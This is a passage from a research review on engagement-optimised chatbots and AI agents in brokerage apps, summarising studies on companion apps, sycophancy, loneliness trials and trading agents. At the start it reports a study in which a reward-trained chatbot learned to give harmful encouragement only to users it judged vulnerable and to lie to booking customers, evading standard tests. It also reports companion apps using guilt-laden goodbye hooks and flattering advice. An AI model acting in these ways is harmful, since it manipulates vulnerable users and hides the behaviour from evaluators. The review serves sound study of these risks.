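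The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and nearly everyone else sensible advice. It could identify those users from their background descriptions, which suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. The model learned to treat the two groups differently because doing so earned the highest total reward, though no one had told it to look for vulnerable people.

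Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity hardly registered the change. Reading conversations might not reveal it either. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads conversations from 50 random users has a 36% chance of seeing none from a susceptible user.

The attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data made little difference, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying, but the assistant began talking customers out of their trips.

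The study's weakness is that its users were simulated, and the researchers decided what those users would reward. How far the results apply to real products depends on whether at least a small share of real users reward harmful answers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so one in a thousand would be half a million people.

Later work with real users has found milder problems, such as Meta's repeated goodbyes and a bias towards flattery in thumbs-up data. But Meta's two papers report averages across all users or types of conversation, which could hide a change that affects one person in 50.

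Rewarding a chatbot for later results in a conversation might teach it subtler ways to influence people. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding results up to ten steps later, but the training was too unstable to make the chatbot noticeably more harmful. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) describes a method that simulates how a conversation might continue and trains the model to give replies that lead to stronger engagement. The method worked in tests on emotional support and persuasion for good causes. In those tests, engagement meant a reaction related to the conversation's purpose, which is a better target than time spent chatting.

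### Memory, suggestions and messages that come first

Product features can increase use even if the model stays the same. Memory saves people from repeating themselves, but it also makes switching to a rival less attractive. Suggested questions make it easier to continue a conversation. *WaLLM* (2025) describes a WhatsApp chatbot with a button that suggests follow-up questions, one of four engagement features its developers tried.

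Meta found that letting users ask its AI characters for images raised engagement breadth by 1.7%. When the characters began sending images without being asked, breadth rose by a further 2.1%, although that version included other improvements.

Messages that an assistant sends first can be helpful, like a broker's alerts, such as a notice that a flight has been cancelled. But they also make return visits a poor measure of quality. If a chatbot writes "How did the interview go?" and the user answers, next-day retention rises even if the conversation is no better. A company could avoid this by counting only the visits that users start themselves, or by sending the messages to a random group and later asking everyone whether they wanted them.

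Time in the app is an even worse measure for personal agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A good agent might book a doctor's appointment while the user does something else. Counting completed tasks would be better, but it could still reward an agent for finding unnecessary things to do.

### Who pays for heavy use

Unlike a broker, an AI company can lose money on its keenest users, because every answer takes computing power. A simple formula for the monthly profit from one user is

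profit = F + (a + u − k) × n

where F is the subscription fee, n is the number of messages, and a, u and k are the advertising revenue, usage fee and computing cost per message.

Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each message costs the company one cent. The company makes $17 a month on a subscriber who sends 300 messages and loses $10 on one who sends 3,000. Under a flat fee, the most profitable customers are those who pay every month and rarely use the product.

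But people who seldom use a product tend to cancel it. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscription lasts ten months, and the 300-message customer is worth $170. If doubling their use to 600 messages halved the cancellation rate, that customer would be worth $280. A flat fee therefore gives a company a reason to encourage regular visits but not long ones.

Advertising rewards heavy use. If each message brought in two cents from advertisers, a free user who sent 3,000 messages would bring in $60, ten times as much as one who sent 300. Usage fees also reward heavy use, although customers who see the bill have a reason to hold back. A commission on purchases would give the company behind a personal agent an incentive much like a broker's.

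Computing costs restrain companies. Chai found that choosing among 16 replies instead of four made conversations about 14% longer, but it stayed with four because of the cost and the delay. Meta trained larger versions of its character model but used only the smaller ones in its products.

Competition pushes AI companies to increase use, even when the extra use loses money in the short run. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure and told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also needed billions of dollars from investors, who tend to like growth.

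### Stated aims and inferred ones

Two months before that memo, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) had told users, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention". The company said that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

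The statement and the memo are consistent, since a company can want more daily users without wanting each one to stay longer. But return visits are evidence of usefulness only if people come back for good reasons, and HH had brought people back partly by flattering them.

Outsiders know more about some companies' aims than others'. Chai, Slingshot and the Meta team behind the AI characters wrote that they were optimising for engagement or retention. OpenAI has confirmed that it used thumbs-up ratings in training and looked at usage when testing new versions, and its employees say return visits helped HH win. The evidence about OpenAI doesn't show that it trained ChatGPT directly to bring people back.

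A chatbot's behaviour is weaker evidence of optimisation for engagement than a list of its reward signals and their weights, along with the figures used to decide each release. Flattery could come from training on engagement, but also from paid reviewers who prefer to be agreed with, or from the human writing that the model first learned from. Follow-up questions are no more reliable a sign, since the chatbots Meta trained on heart reactions asked fewer of them. Meta published the weights for that experiment, while OpenAI has named some of its signals but not their weights.

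## Measured effects of engaging chatbots on their users

Companies' own tests show that they can get people to write more to a chatbot or return to it more often, but these tests seldom record how users are doing. Academic experiments have begun to measure this. Most test only one of three things: whether a chatbot's design affects how much people use it, whether use causes harm, or whether the design directly causes harm.

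### A month of daily conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly gave each person a text chatbot, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice instructed to be more expressive and responsive. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss a personal topic each day, an impersonal topic each day or anything they liked.

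People used the text chatbot for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.56 minutes and the engaging voice for 6.16. The engaging voice therefore increased use by 42% over text but only 11% over the neutral voice. The 11% better reflects the effect of an engaging manner, because speaking and typing take different amounts of time. This is randomised evidence that design affects use, although the five-minute instruction makes it hard to know how long people would have talked without it.

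The trial's findings on welfare are harder to interpret. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those who used voice finished slightly less lonely than those who used text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, meaning they felt less need for it and less distress at being separated from it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one. The most engaging version therefore did slightly better than text, the opposite of what critics would expect.

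But comparing people at equal use leaves out part of what a design does:

total effect = effect at equal use + effect of the extra use

Adjusting for time spent removes the effect of extra use, which is critics' main worry about engagement. It also weakens the randomisation, because someone who talks to a plain text chatbot for ten minutes a day may be lonelier, or keener on chatbots, than someone who talks to a lively voice chatbot for just as long.

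The trial's most alarming results are correlations. People who used the chatbot more finished the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week, for example, may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more as a result. Participants also used the chatbot for an average of only 5.32 minutes a day, and the maximum was under 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

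Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell very slightly across all participants. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues couldn't rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer artificial friends and partners, have an obvious chance to keep users talking when they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with a companion and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps and looked for replies that used guilt, pressure or a hook to delay the user from leaving.

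Such replies followed 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. Chai had the lowest rate, even though its developers had openly described optimising for longer conversations. These replies are therefore a poor guide to how a company trains its chatbot. Some popular characters may produce them simply because they imitate possessive people.

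The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes well-being, produced no manipulative replies. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discloses that De Freitas advises the company behind Flourish and owns shares in it.

To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and his co-authors had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion's answer varied at random, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

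| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "One more thing" to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Refusal to let the user go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaint about an unanswered question | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Plea not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

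The "one more thing" hook kept people about six times as long as the friendly farewell did. The abstract gives a larger figure, up to 14 times, but only the increase in messages comes close to that. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hook made them more curious but no more likely to expect to enjoy carrying on. This resembles the impulsive phase in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a visit gets longer without becoming more valuable to the user. The effect was the same after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't seem to require a long-standing attachment.

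De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, often politely.

Some tactics could drive customers away. In one experiment, 1,137 other people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a 100-point scale. The rating was 46 after a neutral goodbye and 74 when the chatbot refused to let the user go. With the "one more thing" hook it was 43, about the same as for the neutral goodbye. A company tracking cancellations might therefore drop the refusal and keep the hook, which also keeps people chatting longer.

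These experiments test how a chatbot's design affects use, but they don't measure welfare. Even the most effective hook kept people only about 82 seconds longer than the friendly farewell did. The participants also said goodbye because the software prompted them to, so many may have had no pressing reason to leave. Someone trying to get to sleep at 1 a.m. might resist the hook more firmly, or be harmed more by staying.

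### Advice from a chatbot that takes the user's side

Flattery could harm users even if it doesn't increase the time they spend with a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of disputes where members of a Reddit forum had decided the user was in the wrong.

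The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The other two experiments used invented conflicts and a single written reply. The table shows how people who received endorsement differed from those who received disapproval, on seven-point scales.

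| Rating | Real conflict | Invented conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 points (25%) | +1.55 and +2.07 points (43% and 62%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 points (10%) | −1.04 and −1.34 points (21% and 28%) |

In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Yet in the discussions of real conflicts, people rated the flattering chatbot's replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Their judgement of the conflict was not affected by whether the tone was friendly or machine-like, or by being told that the advice came from a human.

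The study tests whether a chatbot's design affects use, measured as intention to return, and whether it causes harm, measured as worse judgement. The evidence of harm is clearer for the invented conflicts, because outsiders had already decided who was in the wrong. In the real conflicts, nobody heard the other side, and some people who refused to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. Participants gave all their ratings straight after one conversation, and Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether anyone later made up with the other person.

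Cheng and colleagues' study also had no neutral chatbot, so the gap between its groups combines the effect of flattery with that of criticism, which may have made people think again. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared flattery with neutral advice in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams asked different questions, but this suggests that criticism accounts for part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found.

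Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial in which they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, chosen because uncritical support might be bad for the user.

People who used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one, a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The two groups spent the same amount of time with other people, and their emotional well-being did not differ. Those who used the flattering chatbot became relatively more inclined to take personal problems to it rather than to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

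This is some of the most direct evidence linking design to harm, because the same underlying model gave both kinds of advice and the trial lasted weeks. But of the four main outcomes the researchers chose in advance, flattery clearly changed only the preference for the chatbot's advice. It had no clear effect on how well people felt understood by others, their intellectual humility or how highly they rated themselves. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so that result needs repeating.

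When another 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than people who picked another chatbot to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

### Wanting more and enjoying it less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in those numbers that made the model warmer and more personal, and more likely to talk as if it had feelings. They then added some multiple of it while the model was writing:

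h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's usual internal state, v is the direction and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the chatbot was most relationship-seeking, at 0 it behaved normally, and at −1 it was cold and formal.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses. Each person talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares people whose chatbot had a positive dose with those whose chatbot had a negative one. "Emotional health" combines depression, anxiety and general well-being, and "social health" combines loneliness and social connection.

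| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

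The relationship-seeking chatbots began with an 11-point lead in how engaging people found them, but this shrank to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Over the same period, people's sadness at parting grew, and grew faster with these chatbots. Psychologists describe this as "wanting" something more while "liking" it less. But most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Company tests that last two days or a week would mostly measure the early enthusiasm.

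A higher dose (λ) didn't always have a bigger effect. Attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at about λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved as if λ were 0.28.

The results show no clear benefit or harm to health. The intervals are narrow, so a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot probably changed emotional health by no more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation on average, for better or worse. This is reassuring about brief daily use by ordinary adults, but it doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people or harm from much heavier use.

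The researchers also sorted people by whether their wanting and liking had risen or fallen. They describe the 23% who wanted the chatbot more but liked it less as showing signs of dependency. That proportion is less worrying than it sounds, because wanting rose for about 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so 28% would have been in this group if the two trends were unrelated. The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence, and implies one extra person with this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one.

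The topic of conversation affected people's health slightly more than the chatbot's manner did. Those assigned to emotional topics finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those assigned to British politics. The researchers suspect that emotional conversations replaced something more useful, rather than doing direct damage.

This trial tests whether a chatbot's design leads to harm, but its evidence on use is incomplete. The researchers fixed the number of conversations, so they measured how much people wanted to continue, not how much they would have chosen to use the chatbot.

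### Giving up AI for two weeks

Researchers can also test whether use causes harm by taking the product away. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block more than 30 services.

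Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. A change of that size would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The two-week group also reported seeing more people face to face, and worked about as long as before. In written answers, some described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from ChatGPT. There was no significant effect on their emotional state or wider well-being.

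Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group said they were still using AI less, but records from participants who shared their ChatGPT data showed no significant difference in use between the groups. Perhaps the two-week group had kept up the habit of asking other people.

These results call for caution. The final survey reached 86% of the two-week group but only 74% of the one-day group, although adjusting for this gave similar results. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have just given something up may look for signs that it did them good. The sample included only people willing to go without AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who valued it most. Zhao and colleagues designed the study to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations, and a small effect that barely reaches significance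 is often an overestimate.

If the result holds up, an assistant can make people lonelier simply by being useful, and removing flattery and features designed to keep people engaged wouldn't eliminate this effect.

Evidence on companion apps covers a longer period but is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, only 439 answered the second, though the researchers corrected for this statistically. They also didn't assign anyone to use a companion, and people may turn to one because they are losing touch with their friends.

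### Chatbots that seem to help

Some chatbots appear to benefit their users. Cachia and colleagues randomly assigned 486 American students to use the Flourish app or join a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive mood. Their loneliness had also fallen slightly faster, and they felt a stronger sense of belonging. The app had no significant effect on negative mood, depression, anxiety or stress.

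Flourish has badges and streaks like those in many engagement-driven apps, but it also suggests things to do away from the screen, such as paying someone a compliment. The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show which part helped. Students on the waiting list knew they weren't getting the app yet, which could exaggerate the benefit. Two of the paper's authors also work for the company.

Companions can also relieve loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews an experiment in which talking to one helped more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, texting a companion daily reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. A companion may therefore help someone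 who would otherwise spend the evening watching videos, but less than a new friend would.

In a 2025 study cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, Luettgau and colleagues concluded that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that their well-being doesn't improve.

### Training for engagement and following welfare

None of these studies randomly assigned people to either a model trained for engagement or a similar model without that training, and then tracked their welfare. Kirk and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues came closest, but they chose the chatbot's behaviour themselves. Training on engagement might produce something milder, such as the repeated goodbyes of Meta's chatbot, or tactics that no researcher had thought to test. In their own experiments, Chai and Meta randomly assigned people to differently trained or selected chatbots, but they reported engagement and not whether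 users were lonelier or happier.

A company could fill the gap by adding a short questionnaire to a test it already runs. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in loneliness would take about 6,300 people in each group, by the sample-size formula used earlier for the British trading experiment. That is a tiny fraction of a large chatbot's users. It would be harder to get answers from people who had stopped using the chatbot, since those who left because it was making them miserable would be the least likely to reply.

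## AI assistants and agents inside brokerages

Some brokers now put a chatbot or a trading agent in the same app that takes customers' orders, so a conversation can lead straight to a trade that earns the broker money. Robinhood announced an assistant called Cortex in March 2025. An article on Fidelity's website described it as a tool that would summarise stocks and help customers build trades that suited their preferences and risk tolerance, but would not place the orders.

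In May 2026 Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents, which can place orders themselves. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reports that each agent trades from a separate account and can spend only what the customer has deposited there.

That September, Robinhood announced agents for people with no technical skill. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a customer names the agent, picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and types an instruction such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". A planned feature called Loops would let an agent follow a standing instruction, such as to look for opportunities all night. According to Robinhood (2026), the customer has to approve each trade by default but can turn this setting off at any time.

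Roberts wrote that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, while Robinhood said only that the agents were "coming soon" to eligible American customers. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for outside agents. Roberts also wrote that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood was counting uses of its tools, which presumably include price lookups, and the number of trades is unknown. The tool uses average about 200 per account per day.

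Other brokers offer similar products. Fortune (2026) reports that Scalable Capital, a bank in Munich, opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026, so customers can set up savings plans and place trades by typing a request. According to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants*, Interactive Brokers lets AI advise but not trade, and Public has built its own agent.

### How an agent earns money for the broker

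A broker can receive payment for order flow whether a person or an AI agent decides to trade. At the January 2026 rate of 76 cents per hundred S&P 500 shares, an agent that bought and sold a hundred of those shares every trading day would bring Robinhood about $383 a year.

Even when each trade is cheap, an agent can also run up a customer's costs by trading often. At the round-trip costs that Schwarz and colleagues measured, an agent that replaced a whole $5,000 portfolio every week would cost the customer between $182 and $1,196 a year, before counting any losses from bad investment choices.

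Price alerts and confetti work only on people who are looking at their phones. A customer who sets up a Loop and turns off approvals makes one decision, and the trades can continue for months. Time in the app could fall while trading rises, so a regulator who watched only log-ins and screen time would miss the increase in trading.

Robinhood also plans to sell access to specialist data for its agents, at $5 to $30 a month after a free trial. One product looks for unusual options activity, and another detects stocks that are going viral on social media. A $10 subscription costs $120 a year, or 2.4% of a $5,000 account. The $120 is nearly six times the $21 estimated earlier for the extra trading caused by points with a prize draw.

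Running an agent costs money too. Robinhood is offering OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the models in the demonstration, free until the end of 2026, and charges for the others by usage. If the broker pays for the computing, it can recover the cost from an agent that trades, but not from one that studies the market all night and recommends doing nothing.

Brokers also have an incentive in the other direction, because an agent that loses money shrinks the customer's account, and people may stop using it. In *What AI Trading Agents Are Up to on Robinhood*, Mazzilli writes that how much advantage agents give investors is a key question for Robinhood's revenue. But this incentive would restrain the broker only if customers noticed poor results, and many of the Brazilian day traders described earlier seemed not to be keeping track of their losses.

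### Whether people follow the suggestions

In 2024 the Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* reported an experiment in which Canadians divided a hypothetical $20,000 among shares, cash, and bonds or similar investments. They first saw a suggested split from a human adviser, an AI tool or a human adviser using an AI tool. Only some of the suggestions were sound.

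People advised by a human using an AI tool followed the suggestion most closely. Their choices deviated from it 9% less than those of people advised by a human alone and 6% less than those of people advised by AI alone, but neither difference was statistically significant. The OSC found no material difference between AI and human advice and concluded that Canadians trust AI's suggestions, though a small difference could still exist.

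The experiment also showed how hard it is to tell whether someone has followed advice. In the first round, the unsound suggestion was to keep 20% in cash, which is about what people tended to keep anyway, so they appeared to follow the unsound suggestion more closely than the sound one. About three months later, the researchers ran a second round with the same cash allocation in both suggestions and added a group that received no advice. In slides from November 2024, the Ontario Securities Commission (2024) reported that people followed sound suggestions more closely than unsound ones.

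A choice between two funds gives a clearer measure, because one fund can be better in every respect. In one such experiment, a chatbot that promoted the better of two virtual index funds raised the share of people choosing that fund by more than 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by almost 30 points. The chatbot's influence was no weaker when it was presented as a bank's chatbot and the bank's interest was disclosed. Both experiments involved a single choice, so neither shows whether an assistant would make people trade more often.

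### Popular stocks or index funds

If many people ask the same few models what to buy, they could all buy the same stocks. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected daily recommendations from several language models and found that the models mainly chose stocks that got a lot of media attention. The chosen companies appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as the average firm, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). One version of ChatGPT recommended about 20 investments and kept 18–20% of the money in Nvidia. Its portfolio became more concentrated as it made changes.

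This looks like the attention-induced buying on Robinhood, but the models favoured large companies, while the losses after herding on Robinhood came from companies worth less than $1 billion. A rush of small investors is much less likely to push Nvidia's price too high than a small company's. The larger risk for a customer is holding too much of one industry. Institutional Investor reports that semiconductor companies made up 41% of the models' portfolios on average.

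For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances in their own words and request advice on spending and investing. They gave these requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed its advice throughout their lives. GPT-5.2 put most of the risky part of people's portfolios in diversified share funds, and only a few per cent in assets such as individual stocks, gold and cryptocurrency. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

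Choukhmane and colleagues found that the models' advice would have moved most people closer to what economists recommend. They had considered that models built to be engaging might instead tell people what they wanted to hear. The advice also seldom involved rebalancing, so a broker would earn little from customers who followed it.

The two studies are compatible, because a model can recommend an index fund to someone who asks how to save for retirement and Nvidia to someone who asks for stocks. A brokerage app encourages people to ask for stocks when it shows its assistant beside a list of the day's biggest movers.

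Advice can also be similar without being bad. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* describes putting the same investment problem to leading models in 21 countries, using each country's own language. The advice was nearly the same in every country but varied between models. This similarity does little harm if everyone buys the same broad fund, but it would matter if they all bought shares in the same small company.

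### What happens when ChatGPT fails

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used outages to measure ChatGPT's effect on the American stock market in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*. The design resembles the earlier comparison of Robinhood's outages, except that a ChatGPT outage can affect customers of any broker. They found eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting about two hours on average.

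Trading volume fell during the outages, especially in companies with fresh news. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* puts the fall at roughly 10% of average volume, while Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* puts it at roughly 6%. Both articles come from the researchers' own university. Either figure is surprisingly large for a product that was less than a year old. There were only eight outages, so a few unusual afternoons could affect the result.

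The decline began about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT for research rather than to place orders. It was larger among institutions than among small investors. The researchers also found signs that informed trading fell during outages, and that trading with ChatGPT's help made prices more informative in the long run. So an AI tool can increase trading by helping people understand the news, even if nobody tuned it to increase trading.

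The best evidence on small investors comes from a later study, Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026), which covers 21 outages in 2023 and 2024. It compares trading in each stock during an outage with trading in the same stock at the same time of day over the previous five trading days. Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during the outages.

Stock prices also moved together less when ChatGPT was down. A single common pattern explained 17.0% of the variation in stocks' five-minute returns at normal times and 11.4% during outages. Spreads narrowed by 2.5%. *Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality* (2022) similarly reports that trading became easier when Robinhood's inexperienced customers were cut off. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike and leads them to overreact together.

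The evidence for this is mixed. If ChatGPT led small investors to take the same side, the gap between their purchases and sales should have shrunk during ChatGPT outages. The size of that gap didn't change significantly, although it fluctuated more. The signs of overreaction were in selling, not buying, and most were only marginally significant. The study also had no individual account records, so it couldn't link anyone's use of ChatGPT to that person's trades.

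Comparisons over longer periods are harder to interpret because much else happened in the markets after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, including a boom in the shares of AI companies. The Evidence-Based Investor describes research by Aghbabali and colleagues in which small investors traded more in the same direction as one another after the release. Koziatek (2025), in *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors*, reports that small investors' trading has come to resemble that of sophisticated institutions. Both findings could be true if more people now react correctly to the same earnings report.

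### Whether users earn more

Beating the market is hard with any tool. In the study by Carlin and colleagues, the models' portfolios outperformed the S&P 500 but did not significantly outperform similar stocks. *Generative AI and Asset Management* found that hedge funds gained from using AI, partly because they employed people skilled with it, while other funds saw no significant gain.

Models that trade by themselves have done badly in at least one public contest. FT Alphaville's *Claude, make me rich* describes Alpha Arena, a tournament that gave each model $10,000 to trade American technology stocks for two weeks. Together they lost about a third of the money, and more than four-fifths of the portfolios lost money. One complaint was that the models "trade too much". They also made very different decisions when given identical instructions, which counts against the idea that agents will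 all trade the same way. But two weeks is too short to judge skill, and newer models may do better.

None of these results measures what happens to ordinary customers who hand an account to a broker's agent. A broker could find out by running the kind of year-long randomised test suggested earlier for app features. It would make a random half of the customers who ask for an agent wait, and would also count customers' money outside the accounts that agents manage.

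### No public proof that a broker tuned its AI to raise trading

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that a broker trained, instructed or selected an AI assistant to make customers trade more. Robinhood says it wants to be the "#1 place for active traders", but that commercial aim is not evidence of how it sets up its agents.

The closest thing to evidence is WNSTN's *AI That Drives Real Trading Revenue*, an advertisement for an assistant that the company supplied to an American broker. WNSTN claims that customers who used the assistant made 2.3 times as many trades as those who didn't, and that the assistant contributed an estimated 8.4% of the broker's trading revenue. The advertisement shows that at least one supplier sells its assistant as a way to increase trading, but not that the supplier tuned the model for this purpose.

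The comparison is also weak evidence about the assistant's effect, because keen traders are more likely to try a trading assistant. If the assistant caused the whole gap, it would account for 57% of its users' trades. If self-selection explained 70% of the gap, as in the confetti experiment, the assistant would account for 17% of them.

A broker could influence trading without training a model. It could write the assistant's standing instructions, choose which data the assistant sees, or test several versions and keep the one whose users trade most, much as Slingshot did with next-day retention. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, has warned that badly tuned reward functions could lead agents to make decisions that hurt investors, according to The Decoder.

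An outsider could look for such tuning by asking the same model the same customer questions inside and outside a broker's app. If GPT-6 Luna recommended an index fund in ChatGPT but short-dated options in the app, the broker's instructions or data would be the likely cause. The tester would have to give both versions the same information about the customer, and would miss any tuning that affected only a few people.

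### The abandoned American rule

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in brokers' and investment advisers' use of predictive technology. It would have covered any model, algorithm or similar method that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. A conflict would have existed if a firm dealt with investors using technology that took the firm's interest into account, even as one factor among many. If this put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and could not simply have disclosed it.

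If a broker earns money from each trade and trains a model to choose the alert that will produce the most trades, the model is optimising for the firm's revenue, even if revenue appears nowhere in its data. The broker could have complied by choosing alerts based on what helped customers reach their goals, provided it could show that its own revenue no longer changed which alerts it chose.

Brokers and fund managers objected that the definition was broad enough to cover an ordinary spreadsheet. They also argued that existing rules dealt with conflicts of interest, and that American securities law generally lets firms manage them through disclosure. The first objection had some merit, since treating a retirement calculator like a trading agent would create a lot of paperwork for little benefit. The SEC replied that these systems can influence huge numbers of people quickly, in ways that a written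 disclosure can't adequately explain. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, nearly a year before Robinhood opened its accounts to agents.

American brokers must still act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. But Roberts reports that Robinhood doesn't regard hosting agents as giving financial advice, and compares an agent's suggestions to those of a friend or the internet. The comparison is reasonable for an outside agent that the customer has built, but less convincing for one that Robinhood provides, because Robinhood, unlike most friends, can be paid when a customer follows a suggestion. In Canada, firms can't give AI-generated investment advice without human oversight.

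### Disclosure, inspections and a duty to customers

Cielak (2026), in *Predictive Data Analytics in Retail Trading*, proposes that brokers disclose the main factors behind each recommendation or nudge. The calculation would use approximate Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. With two inputs, A and B, the value for A is

½ × [S(A) − S(neither)] + ½ × [S(A and B) − S(B)]

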